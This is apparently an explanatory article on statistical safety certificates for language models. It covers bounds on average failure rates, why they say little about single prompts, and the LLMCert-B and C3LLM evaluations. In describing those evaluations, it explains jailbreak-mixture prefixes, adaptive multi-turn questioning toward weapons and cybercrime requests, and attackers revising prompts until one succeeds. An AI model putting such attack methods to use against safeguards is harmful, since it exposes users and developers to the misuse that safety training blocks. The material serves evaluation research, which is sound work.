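# Failure-rate bounds over prompt distributions and what they say about a single prompt

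## What a failure-rate bound over prompts says

A failure-rate bound is a statistical limit on how often a language model gives a bad answer. A bad answer, or failure, can be whatever the tester is checking for, such as a harmful instruction, a biased remark or a leaked email address. To get a bound, the tester fixes a rule for generating prompts, samples some prompts by that rule, collects the model's answers and counts the failures. A standard formula turns the count into a figure that the model's true failure rate very probably does not exceed. Researchers publish such results as certificates, which state the sampling rule, the method of judging answers, the bound and the level of confidence.

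The bound limits the average failure rate over prompts, though people often misread it as a limit for each prompt. A model can meet a bound of 1% and still fail every time on particular prompts that the sampling rule can produce. People who build certificates assume that such prompts exist. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a programming language for writing these tests, calls localized failures inevitable when the space of possible inputs is so large. It also explains that older methods, which verify a neural network from the inside, do not scale to language models and need access to parameters that companies keep private. Testers therefore treat the model as a black box and use sampling to estimate how often it behaves as intended.

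### The quantities

The prompt distribution, written D, is the rule for sampling prompts, and the bound applies only to D. D can be quite specific. In one set of tests in *BEAVER* (2025), for example, D is uniform over pairs of a base request and an adversarial system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the user's message), with 100 to 200 system prompts for each request.

The judge decides whether an answer is a failure. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) call it the oracle and allow it to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Every number in a certificate depends on the judge's verdicts, so an answer that the judge wrongly passes counts as a success.

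A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random according to probabilities it computes. The same prompt can therefore get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. The per-prompt failure probability, θ(x), is the chance that the judge labels the answer a failure when the prompt is fixed at x and only the random token choices vary. Nazeri and colleagues study this quantity for one prompt at a time.

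The failure rate R is the average of θ(x) over prompts from D:

R = E[θ(X)], where X is a random prompt from D.

If D is a list of a thousand equally likely prompts, R is the mean of their θ values. The certificates discussed here bound R.

R also depends on more than the model's weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies the error rate of an automated judge rather than that of the model it evaluates, but the same set-up applies here. It treats a prompt and its answer as one draw from a joint distribution, where the prompt is drawn from D and the answer is drawn from the model given that prompt. If the weights, the decoding procedure, the system prompt or the prompt distribution changes between test and use, the joint distribution changes too and needs a new certificate.

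### Three kinds of chance

The tester's failure count depends partly on luck, since other prompts, or other answers to the same prompts, could have given a different count. The confidence level accounts only for this luck. At 95% confidence, if many testers repeated the whole procedure on fresh samples, at least 95% of them would publish a bound that holds, although any single published bound either holds or does not.

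After the test, the choice of a new prompt and the decoding of the model's answer are also random. R combines these two sources of randomness into one number, which is convenient but makes it hard to draw conclusions about a single prompt.

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies trained by reinforcement learning, separates the confidence level from the failure probability a user will tolerate. Likewise, in "95% confidence that the model succeeds at least 99% of the time", 95% is the confidence level of the test and 99% is the lower bound on the model's success rate on D, and neither is the probability that a given answer is safe.

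A failure rate can also have a confidence interval when decoding involves no randomness. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in generated text, used temperature 0, at which the model always takes its most probable token. Its confidence intervals reflected the random choice of prompts. The testers drew 15 tasks per language from a larger pool, and another random seed would have produced a different set of 180 prompts.

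### From a count to a bound

Suppose the tester draws n prompts independently, takes one answer to each and finds k failures. The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a probability. For an upper bound at 95% confidence, imagine that the true failure rate is some value u. The chance of seeing k failures or fewer is then

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · u^j · (1 − u)^(n − j),

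where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n answers fail. This chance shrinks as u grows. The upper bound is the u at which it has dropped to exactly 5%. For any larger failure rate, a result this good would turn up less than one time in twenty.

With no failures at all the sum has a single term, (1 − u)^n. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n once n is more than a few dozen.

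If 299 prompts produce no failures, the formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/299) = 0.00997, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that R is at most 1%. This is the smallest failure-free sample that gives a 1% bound, since 298 prompts give 1.0002%. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts without a failure.

Nazeri and colleagues use a slightly different convention, a two-sided interval with half of the permitted error at each end, so their zero-failure bound is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), with α = 0.05 for 95% confidence. The same 299 clean prompts then give a bound of 1.23%. Comparing two certificates therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

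Lee (2026) ran this test in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*. Each "prompt" was a randomly generated stream of about 43,700 events, and the system passed only if it read every event correctly. It passed 299 of 299, which gives a lower bound of 0.99003 on the pass rate. When Lee repeated the test on a fresh machine with 299 new streams, 298 passed, the bound fell to 0.984, and the system missed its target of 0.99. Meeting that target with one failure requires a sample of 473. In a separate run of that size, 472 passed, which narrowly met the target.

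The two runs of 299 can be consistent with each other. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2% has a clean run of 299 about 55% of the time, so one clean run followed by one with a single failure would not be unusual. The change of machine may also have played a part, but Lee did not find the cause of the misreading. Even at a true rate of exactly 1%, a clean run happens 4.95% of the time, which is within the 5% error that 95% confidence allows.

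Larger samples give tighter bounds of the same kind. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates ordinary English into a formal engineering notation and revises its output until a checker accepts it. The checker accepted the output in all 604 test cases, which gives a success rate of at least about 99.5% at 95% confidence. The paper rightly limits this result to prompts like those in the benchmark, with the tested controller, checker and models, and explicitly makes no claim about arbitrary English input. Even within the benchmark's distribution, the figure is an average over prompts.

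### How unevenly the failures can fall

An average of 1% does put some limit on how bad individual prompts can be. Choose a threshold t and let s be the share of prompts in D with θ(x) of at least t. Those prompts alone contribute at least s · t to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So s · t ≤ R, and therefore

s ≤ R / t.

This is Markov's inequality. For a failure rate of at most 1% it gives the following limits.

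| Per-prompt failure probability of at least | Largest possible share of prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 (fails every time) | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% |

So up to 1% of prompts may fail every time, or up to 2% may fail at least half the time. Both limits can't be reached at once, because either one would account for the whole bound on R. The limits hold with the same confidence as that bound. Tightening them requires further information, because for each row there is a possible model that reaches the limit exactly, with θ equal to the threshold on the stated share of prompts and zero on the rest.

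Developers who fine-tune a model, meaning they train a finished model further, often require that its average loss of safety on a set of test examples stay below some limit μ. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove that this limit can hold while a share α of the examples gets worse by more than a threshold τ, whenever α · τ is less than μ. They use the same two-valued construction, with a degradation slightly above τ on the share α and zero everywhere else. They propose constraining the share of badly affected examples directly. This improves on the average limit for training, but it still bounds only a share and doesn't identify which prompts are affected.

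### Two models that the test cannot tell apart

Two hypothetical models with the same failure rate, R = 0.01, show the extremes of how failures can be spread across prompts. Model A fails with probability θ(x) = 0.01 on every prompt. Model B always fails on 1% of prompts (θ(x) = 1) and never fails on the other 99% (θ(x) = 0).

Users would experience the two models very differently. With model A, any request can occasionally get a bad answer, but every request can also get a good one. With model B, most users will never see a failure, but someone whose request is in the bad set will get a bad answer every time. A test that takes one answer per independently drawn prompt cannot distinguish the two models, however many prompts it uses.

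The proof is short. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the prompts, drawn independently from D, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the answer to Xᵢ is a failure and 0 if not. Given the prompt, Yᵢ equals 1 with probability θ(Xᵢ). Averaging over the draw of the prompt,

P(Yᵢ = 1) = E[θ(Xᵢ)] = R.

Yᵢ takes only the values 0 and 1, so this one number fixes its whole distribution. The prompts are independent and each gets its own separate answer, so the Yᵢ are independent as well. Any particular sequence of results with k failures therefore has probability

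R^k · (1 − R)^(n − k).

The formula depends on θ only through its average. Models A and B share that average, so any sequence of results is as likely from A as from B. Each has a 4.95% chance of no failures on 299 prompts. On a million prompts, each would fail about 10,000 times, with the same scatter around that figure. More data makes the estimate of R more precise but doesn't help distinguish A from B.

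The proof covers only the pass and fail labels, which are all that the Clopper–Pearson formula uses. A tester who also keeps the prompts may notice that the failures have something in common. That is useful evidence, but it isn't part of the certificate, and it is unavailable when no prompt fails. Running each prompt more than once would also help distinguish the models, since model B repeats its failures and model A mostly does not.

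*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point in terms of variance. The total variance of a test score is the variance between prompts, which arises because some are harder than others, plus the average variance within a prompt, which arises because the model's answers to it vary. For a model with a failure rate of 1%, the total variance for a single answer is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. All of this variance is within prompts for model A and between prompts for model B. We can measure only the total with one answer per prompt, and need several answers per prompt to measure the two parts.

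Real systems show both patterns. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in February 2026 to introduce its guidance on statistics for AI evaluation, gives an example. A group of language models scored roughly 83% on average on two reasoning tasks, one made of word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The tasks differed in a way the average score didn't show. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question and differed more from question to question, which is closer to model B, while the results on the logic task were closer to model A.

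At temperature 0 there is not even a choice. If decoding is fully deterministic, every θ(x) is either 0 or 1, and a failure rate of 1% means that the model fails every time on 1% of prompts. Model B sounds like a contrived counterexample, but in this common test setting it is simply what a failure rate of 1% amounts to. (Hardware blurs the picture slightly: Lee found that internal scores shifted between machines running identical inputs.)

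### The misreading and its best defence

A clean run of 299 supports this statement, at 95% confidence: if a prompt is drawn at random from D and the model answers it, the chance of failure is at most 1%. The misreading is that for every prompt in D, the chance of failure is at most 1%. In symbols, the test supports

E[θ(X)] ≤ 0.01,

and the misreading is

θ(x) ≤ 0.01 for every x in D.

In the supported statement, the 1% bounds the chance of failure over both the random draw of the prompt and the decoding. The misreading applies the same bound to every fixed prompt, so only the decoding is random. This changes the quantifier from "for a random prompt" to "for all prompts". The misreading implies the supported statement, but model B shows that the converse is false. The two are easy to confuse because "a prompt from D" can mean either a random prompt or any prompt.

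It also appears in formal work. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) proposes a decoding method that checks an answer claim by claim, backtracks when a claim looks unsafe, and comes with a certified limit on risk. The paper defines risk for a given input x, and its first theorem bounds the risk at x by a computed number with probability at least 1 − δ. But the proof uses the expected risk and the average over a calibration sample, so it bounds only the expected risk. Suppose a system has risk 1 on a fifth of prompts and risk 0 on the rest. With a large calibration sample, the computed number settles a little above 0.2, so the bound fails on one new prompt in five, far more often than a δ of 0.05 would permit. The experiments compare the limit with average risk on test sets, and the discussion of limitations describes it as a bound on the evaluation distribution. Both fit the weaker reading,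 so the method seems sound as a bound on the average, but the theorem's wording is too strong.

R is still useful in a single case. Suppose an operator knows only that the next prompt will come from D. By the law of total probability, the chance that the answer will be a failure is the average of θ over the prompts that might arrive, which is R. This holds for model B as well as model A, because the operator does not know whether the prompt lies in the bad 1%, and the chance that it does is 1%. Over many such occasions about one answer in a hundred will fail, and no other single figure would be a better forecast. The operator can therefore correctly conclude, subject to the confidence level, that the next answer has at most a 1% chance of being a failure. An operator who handles a steady stream of prompts from D and cares only about the total number of failures needs nothing more detailed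 than R.

The defence holds only while the operator hasn't seen the prompt. Once the prompt x is known, the chance of failure is θ(x), which under model B is either 0 or 1. Someone who reads the prompt and has no idea whether it is riskier than others could reasonably keep betting at 1%, but that figure would then rest on a judgement that nothing in the prompt bears on its risk, which the test did not check. Researchers who want a figure for a known prompt try to estimate one for that prompt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), for example, aims to predict a prompt's risk before the model has given any unsafe answer to it.

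The defence also fails if we don't see the exact prompt but know that it belongs to some recognisable group. If the group makes up a share Δ of D, the failure rate inside it can be as high as R/Δ, by the same arithmetic as before. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses this step in a proof, where an overall failure rate of at most ε on a mixture of prompts guarantees only that the average failure rate on a subset with weight Δ is at most ε/Δ. If 5% of the prompts in D are in Portuguese, an overall failure rate of 1% allows a rate of 20% on Portuguese prompts. If the share is 1% or less, all of them could fail. The certificate for the English-to-notation system has the same gap, because its 604 cases mix four underlying models. If each model supplied a quarter of the cases, an overall failure rate just under 0.5% would allow a rate of nearly 2% for one of them. For a user who works with only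 that model, the larger number is the relevant one.

The defence is weakest when somebody chose the prompt, because a chosen prompt comes from a distribution other than D. If no prompt is more than c times as likely under the new distribution as under D, the new failure rate is at most c · R. When R is 1%, a c of 3 gives a bound of 3%, and a c of 100 or more gives a bound that rules nothing out. The person choosing the prompt need not have bad intentions. A pharmacist who asks about the same few drugs all day is not sampling from D either, and if one of those questions is in model B's bad set, the pharmacist will see the failure repeatedly.

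An attacker deliberately searches for the bad set, revising a prompt after each answer until something works. Against model B, one success is enough because the same prompt will work every time afterwards, whatever the average failure rate over D. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a related problem in security testing, where average attack success rates are not a sound basis for comparing two models because the evaluator keeps adapting the questions to the model under attack.

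Filling D with hostile prompts makes the test more demanding but does not remove the problem. Lamb and colleagues point out that the prompts must be sampled independently but can have any content, and one of the datasets in their certificates consists of attempts to break a model's safety training. A certificate based on that dataset covers the next attempt sampled from it, but not a prompt that an attacker rewrites after reading the model's reply, because that prompt is no longer sampled from the dataset.

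## Two published certificates: biased answers and dangerous conversations

LLMCert-B certifies how often a language model avoids bias when prompts differ only in the demographic group they mention. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) present it in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, with results for nine models current in 2024. C3LLM, from an overlapping team, applies the same statistics to whole conversations about weapons and cybercrime. Both teams describe their sampling rules in enough detail to work out what their results mean for a single prompt.

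### Fifty random prefixes

Each LLMCert-B test starts from one sentence. The gender tests use 250 partial sentences about professions from BOLD, a dataset for studying bias in generated text. The researchers turned each one into a pair of prompts that ask the model to complete the sentence, one with a male subject and one with a female subject. The pair stays fixed throughout the test.

The tester draws a random prefix, a piece of text that goes in front of both prompts. The model answers both prompts at temperature 1, and a program called the bias detector compares the two answers and labels them biased or unbiased. After 50 prefixes, the Clopper–Pearson formula converts the number of unbiased results into a 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased result. Here x is a pair of prompts with its prefix, θ(x) is the chance that the detector labels the two answers biased, and D is the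 distribution of prefixes for that one sentence.

The researchers used three kinds of prefix. A random prefix is 100 tokens, each drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary. A mixture prefix starts from a well-known jailbreak, a text people wrote to get models to ignore their safety training. At each gap between the jailbreak's instructions, the sampler inserts each instruction from a second jailbreak with probability 0.2. It then replaces each token in the result with a random one with probability 0.01. The third kind adds noise to the jailbreak's internal numerical representation, so it works only on models whose internals are open.

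Many of the published intervals are (0.93, 1.0) or close to it, which is the best result that 50 draws can give. The interval is two-sided, like those of Nazeri and colleagues, so 50 unbiased results give a lower end of 0.025^(1/50) = 0.929 and an upper end of 1. A model that never fails always gets this interval, but a model that fails 1% of the time also gets it in 61% of tests. One biased result lowers the lower end to 0.89. Chaudhary and colleagues chose 50 draws because their bounds changed little with more. Fifty draws are enough to tell a good model from a bad one, but not to detect rare failures. With 500 unbiased results, the lower end would be 0.993.

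### GPT-3.5 with gibberish and with a jailbreak

For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the BOLD sentences, the average interval was (0.92, 1.0) with random prefixes and (0.44, 0.67) with the jailbreak mixture. The researchers also ran the original jailbreak as a fixed prefix, five times per sentence, and 50.2% of the results were unbiased. With no prefix, 99.5% were unbiased. Only the rule for choosing the prefix differed between these results. Quoting the first interval as "GPT-3.5 is at least 92% unbiased" would therefore omit the most important qualification, that the prefixes were random.

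As Chaudhary and colleagues point out, the random sampler gives a non-zero probability to every jailbreak of the right length, including those nobody has discovered. But that probability is far too small to matter. They estimate that there are about 10^10,000 possible texts of 2,000 tokens, which implies 10^5 choices per token. A 100-token prefix then has (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible values, so the sampler draws any given one with probability 10^−500. Even with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the probability would be about 10^−450.

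Suppose attackers had a list of a trillion working jailbreaks, each exactly 100 tokens long. Making the model resist all of them would lower R by at most 10^−488, which is too little for any feasible number of draws to detect. A jailbreak of 99 or 101 tokens isn't in D. A failure rate of 7%, which 50 draws without a failure don't rule out, is compatible with 7 × 10^498 prefixes that fail every time.

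The mixture distribution is much closer to a real attack. The sampler sometimes inserts nothing and changes no token, so D includes the original jailbreak, though the sampler rarely produces it. (If the jailbreak were 300 tokens long, the chance of leaving every token alone would be about 5%, before counting the insertions.) For Vicuna-13B, an open model, the researchers tested 48 statements of racial stereotypes from another dataset, DecodingTrust. The average interval for the mixture was (0.92, 1.0), but with the original jailbreak as a fixed prefix, only 76.2% of results were unbiased.

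Both figures can be right. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that their changes sometimes weaken the jailbreak, which would make most of the mixture less dangerous than the original. But an attacker who copies the original from a website will get the 76%. For GPT-4, the gap went the other way. It gave unbiased results 99.9% of the time on the BOLD sentences with the original jailbreak, but its average interval for the mixture was (0.80, 0.96), so testing only the original would have missed most of the bias.

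### Averaging 250 certificates

LLMCert-B produces one certificate per sentence, and each interval in the published table runs from the average of the 250 lower ends to the average of the 250 upper ends. As a statement about the average sentence, the interval is very cautious, because each lower end is below the success rate in its own sample and the sampling errors of 250 tests largely cancel. It isn't a bound for any particular sentence.

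The widths of the averaged intervals suggest that success rates differed widely between sentences. If GPT-3.5 had the same success rate on all 250 sentences under the jailbreak mixture, about 0.56, a typical certificate would run from about 0.41 to 0.70, and the average width would be about 0.28. The published average width is only 0.23. Clopper–Pearson intervals are widest when the success rate is near a half and narrower towards 0 or 1, so many of the sentences must have had rates well away from the average, some higher and some lower, though the table doesn't identify those with lower rates.

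Each certificate's interval also has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so for each model and type of prefix we can expect up to 12 or 13 of the 250 intervals to miss, and about half of those could be too favourable to the model. The actual number is probably lower, because the Clopper–Pearson method is conservative. Chaudhary and colleagues checked this by simulating 1,000 tests of 50 draws at each of 11 true success rates, and the intervals contained the true rate more than 95% of the time at every rate.

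Nobody can tell from the results which intervals missed the true value. A tester who wanted 95% confidence that all 250 certificates hold at once could divide the permitted error by 250, to 0.0002 each. The lower end of the interval after 50 clean results would then fall from 0.93 to 0.83.

### The bias detector

For the BOLD sentences, the bias detector uses a classifier to score how favourably each answer portrays a person. It flags a pair of answers if their scores differ by more than a threshold or if either answer is hostile enough on its own. Refusals count as unbiased, which explains part of the good results for several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

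The researchers compared this detector with human judgement on 490 pairs of answers from seven models. Three people labelled each pair, and the detector agreed with the majority label in 76% of cases. When the detector flagged a pair, the annotators agreed 93% of the time, but the detector caught only half of the pairs they considered biased. These figures imply that the annotators found bias in about 45% of the pairs and the detector in about 24%.

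Chaudhary and colleagues correctly conclude that a perfect detector would have given worse results for the models. They also suggest that combining many observations often smooths out the detector's errors. Errors in opposite directions cancel, but here the misses outnumber the false alarms by about 13 to 1, so more draws would narrow the interval without correcting for the misses. If the detector misses half of all biased pairs regardless of the model and prefix, then 50 clean results are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, twice the 7% on the certificate.

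### "Any prompt"

The abstract of the LLMCert-B paper describes bounds on the probability of unbiased responses "for any set of counterfactual prompts" sampled from a distribution. Counterfactual prompts differ only in demographic group. "Any" here means one set, whichever is sampled, as in "pick any card", so the abstract describes a bound on R. The misreading is to take it as a claim about every set, as in "any card in this pile is red".

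The same ambiguity appears in a related certificate for reading comprehension. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) describes bounds on the probability that a model "correctly answers any prompt drawn from these distributions". "Drawn from" favours the first meaning but doesn't rule out the second, because every prompt in D could be drawn.

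*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), an earlier version, describes the procedure. The sampler picks a random chain of facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, and turns the chain into a multiple-choice question. In one template, the question is which drug treats one disease but is dangerous for patients with another. The prompt includes background text with the facts needed to answer, and the harder tests shuffle this text and add irrelevant passages. Each certificate uses 250 sampled prompts.

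With the irrelevant passages, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average interval of (0.92, 0.98) across nine types of medical question. An average failure rate of 8% would allow the model to fail about 60% of the time on one type, even if the upper limit for each of the others were 1.5%, the lowest that 250 draws can give. A doctor with one question about one patient might reasonably take "any prompt" to include that question, but the certificate doesn't support that reading.

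LLMCert-B formally defines its quantity as a probability over sets of prompts drawn from the distribution, and elsewhere refers to a "random" set. It states that a model's output will always be biased in some cases, so it measures a probability instead of trying to prove that bias never occurs. It calls its specifications average-case because the prefixes don't come from a distribution of proven worst cases, and it explicitly contrasts its guarantee over distributions with guarantees for individual prompts. The 2024 reading-comprehension paper also studies average-case performance, and notes that a single failing example would defeat any all-or-nothing certificate.

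So the authors do not hold the mistaken view, but someone who reads only the abstract could easily come away with it. An earlier workshop abstract, *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, was even looser. It referred to a correct answer on "any relevant knowledge comprehension prompt" and did not mention a distribution. The later abstracts improve on this by naming the distribution, but "a randomly drawn prompt" would remove the ambiguity.

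The term "worst case" is similarly confusing. Chaudhary and colleagues write that when one model's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the first is superior in the worst case with high confidence. They mean the lowest average that the interval allows, not the worst prompt. The model with the better average may still do worse on many individual questions.

The group has since expressed its bias and medical tests in a common language, *Lumos*. *Lumos*, by Chaudhary and colleagues, also includes a privacy certificate built from bounds on each sampled prompt.

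### Random conversations

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3LLM, which extends the method from single prompts to conversations. The researchers started from 68 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection for testing safety. Of these requests, 28 concern chemical and biological weapons and 40 concern cybercrime. For each request, other language models wrote 100 milder questions that approach the same subject indirectly, for example through the life of a historical figure. The researchers then formed a graph by linking questions of similar meaning, leaving out near-duplicates.

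A test conversation consists of five different questions from this graph. GPT-4o judges the answers, and the conversation counts as catastrophic if any of the five reveals the information sought in the original harmful request. The researchers drew 50 conversations for each certificate and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a catastrophic conversation.

The paper uses four rules for choosing the questions. The simplest picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak in front of each one with probability 0.2. Two others follow links in the graph, so that each question relates to the one before, and one of these also forces the last question to be close to the harmful request. The fourth, adaptive rule chooses each question partly by whether the model refused the previous one.

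The table gives results for two of the rules. Each entry shows the median lower end and median upper end across the harmful requests in that category.

| Model | Chemical and biological, random with jailbreaks | Chemical and biological, adaptive | Cybercrime, random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.005–0.137 | 0.005–0.137 | 0.000–0.071 | 0.000–0.071 |
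| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.001–0.106 | 0.001–0.106 | 0.028–0.205 | 0.195–0.467 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.028–0.205 | 0.101–0.337 | 0.086–0.314 | 0.318–0.607 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.212–0.488 | 0.146–0.403 | 0.374–0.663 | 0.393–0.682 |
| Mistral Large | 0.554–0.821 | 0.452–0.735 | 0.652–0.892 | 0.565–0.830 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.554–0.821 | 0.212–0.488 | 0.721–0.935 | 0.543–0.813 |

Wang and colleagues rank Nova Premier and Claude Sonnet 4 as the safest and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 as the riskiest. In the typical cybercrime test with random questions and jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1 produced a catastrophe in 42 or 43 of 50 conversations, while Nova Premier produced none.

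These figures are for conversations, in which a model has five chances to fail. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being catastrophic, 41% of conversations would contain at least one catastrophe. This makes it hard to interpret the paper's comparison with a simpler test that sends each question on its own. Wang and colleagues conclude that single-question tests substantially underestimate risk, and they show convincingly that earlier turns can draw out answers a model would otherwise refuse. But part of the gap between the two tests' results comes from counting conversations instead of answers, and they acknowledge that the tests are not directly comparable.

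Results also vary widely around the medians. For Nova Premier on chemical and biological requests, the typical certificate had between one and three catastrophes in 50 conversations, depending on the rule. Yet in 52 of its 112 certificates in this category, the lower end was more than five percentage points above the failure rate in the single-question test. A lower end above 0.05 requires at least seven catastrophes in 50, so in nearly half of these certificates the model failed in at least 14% of the sampled conversations. Wang and colleagues attribute Nova's low risk largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content. Guardrails that block some subjects completely and let others through would produce this pattern.

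### When the questions depend on the model

Under the adaptive rule, the next question depends on the model's response, so two models get different conversations. If the model answers a question, the sampler gives linked questions that are closer to the harmful request 2.5 times the weight of the others. If the model refuses, the linked questions that are further away get the extra weight instead.

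Suppose that at every step two of the available questions are closer to the harmful request and two are further away. The next question is a closer one with probability 5/7 if the model has just answered and 2/7 if it has just refused. A conversation of five questions has four steps, so the questions move closer at every step in 26% of conversations with a model that always answers and in 0.7% of conversations with a model that always refuses.

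This makes sense as a test of how well a model resists a particular kind of attacker, since real attackers also react to refusals. But the two failure rates are averages over different distributions of questions, so a lower rate doesn't show that a model would do better on the same questions. Its refusals may have led the sampler to choose milder ones. If a developer retrains the model to refuse more often, D changes along with θ. The other three rules don't have this problem because the user's questions don't depend on the model's answers, although earlier answers still become part of the conversation and differ from model to model.

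### Counting dangerous conversations

Wang and colleagues explain the advantage of certificates with an example in which the interval for catastrophic risk is [0.4, 0.6]. They write that, with high confidence, at least 0.4 × n of the n possible sequences of questions can then trigger a catastrophe. They infer this claim about individual sequences from a bound on an average, so the inference needs checking.

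Part of it is right. Let w(x) be the probability that the sampler draws sequence x. The failure rate is the sum of w(x) · θ(x) over all sequences. Sequences with θ(x) = 0 contribute nothing, and each of the others contributes at most w(x), because θ(x) can't exceed 1. Therefore

R ≤ total probability of the sequences with θ(x) > 0.

If R is at least 0.4, the sequences that can fail must have a total probability of at least 0.4.

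That total is a proportion of the sequences only if all sequences are equally likely. They are when the sampler picks five different questions at random from 100. There are about 9 billion such sequences, so at least 3.6 billion of them can trigger a catastrophe. But in the experiments, the random rule also added jailbreaks. The chance that none of the five questions gets one is 0.8^5, or 33%, so a failure rate of 0.4 could come entirely from the other 67% of conversations. The count still holds if "can trigger" includes the help of a jailbreak, but we could conclude nothing from it about the questions on their own.

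The rules that follow links make some sequences far more likely than others. The sampler picks the last question uniformly and works backwards, choosing at each step among the linked questions it hasn't used. Suppose half the questions are in a sparse part of the graph, with two choices at each of the four steps, and the other half are in a dense part, with 20 choices. Then 16 sequences lead to each last question in the sparse part, and 160,000 lead to each one in the dense part. If the sequences in the sparse part always trigger a catastrophe and the others never do, R is 0.5, in the middle of the interval, even though only about one sequence in 10,000 triggers a catastrophe.

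There is also a difficulty with "can". A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives at least a minute probability to almost any text, so θ(x) > 0 may be true of every sequence and mean very little. A more useful claim sets a threshold t and asks how much of D has θ(x) of at least t. Call that share s. Sequences in this share contribute at most s to the average, and the rest contribute at most (1 − s) · t. So R ≤ s + (1 − s) · t, which rearranges to

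s ≥ (R − t) / (1 − t).

If R is at least 0.4, the average alone implies that at least a third of the probability is on sequences that fail at least 10% of the time, and at least a quarter is on sequences that fail at least 20% of the time.

The upper end of the interval, by contrast, puts no limit on the share of sequences that can fail. If it is 0.6, every sequence could have θ(x) = 0.6, as in model A but with a higher rate. The same problem arises with an upper end of 0.071, the lowest that 50 draws can give.

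### Why lower bounds on risk go further

An average lies between the smallest and largest values that go into it, so if R is at least 0.4, some sequence has θ(x) of at least 0.4, and if R is at most 0.6, some sequence has θ(x) of at most 0.6. A lower bound on risk supports a useful claim about prompts because one bad sequence is enough to show that a model is dangerous. An upper bound doesn't, because a safe model needs every sequence to be acceptable and the bound only guarantees that at least one sequence has a low enough θ(x).

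LLMCert-B reports the probability of unbiased answers, so the upper end of its interval gives the lower bound on the failure rate. For GPT-3.5 with the jailbreak mixture, the average upper end of 0.67 implies a failure rate of at least 33%, so the detector must flag the answers at least 33% of the time for at least one combination of sentence and prefix. With random prefixes, the lower end of 0.92 implies a failure rate of at most 8%, but it doesn't guarantee that rate for any particular prefix.

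The judge's false alarms weaken a lower bound on risk, and its missed failures weaken an upper bound. The LLMCert-B detector rarely raises a false alarm but misses half of the bias people notice, so its evidence of bias is much more reliable than its evidence of fairness. If 7% of its flags are wrong, the 33% falls only to about 31%.

A reader still can't identify the bad prompts from a lower bound, but may be able to from the test's records. Chaudhary and colleagues include samples of the model's responses in their certificates, and each response that the judge rightly flags proves that the model can fail on a known prompt. One flagged response doesn't show whether the model fails on that prompt once in a hundred attempts or every time.

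## Prompts that fail every time: the seahorse emoji and planted triggers

There is no seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, includes an octopus, a squid and a jellyfish, but a proposal to add a seahorse failed in 2018. When asked in 2025 whether the emoji existed, several leading language models kept answering that it did. Nobody designed this ordinary question to cause errors, so it is a good first example of a prompt on which a capable model fails repeatedly.

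### The same wrong answer

The question spread after an X user posted ChatGPT's response to it on September 6, 2025. People then tried it on other models, according to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a small test that grew out of the episode. GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had trouble with it when Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher, tested them for the vgel.me post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). Vogel also asked several models a yes-or-no version, and nyxt's summary, *Investigating Why LLMs Falsely Claim a Seahorse Emoji Exists*, describes the results as consistent false positives.

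Random decoding rarely changes the verdict unless the model gives both answers substantial probability. For a yes-or-no question, the verdict usually depends on the first token. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.999, a thousand attempts will produce about one "No". The weights stay the same between attempts, so the next thousand will look much like the first. For this prompt, θ(x) is the probability of "Yes".

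duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel's two suggested reasons why that probability is so high. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so the mistake probably appears in the training data. Unicode also has many other sea creatures, which makes a seahorse a reasonable guess. Both influences are built into the model before anyone asks the question, so asking again doesn't weaken them.

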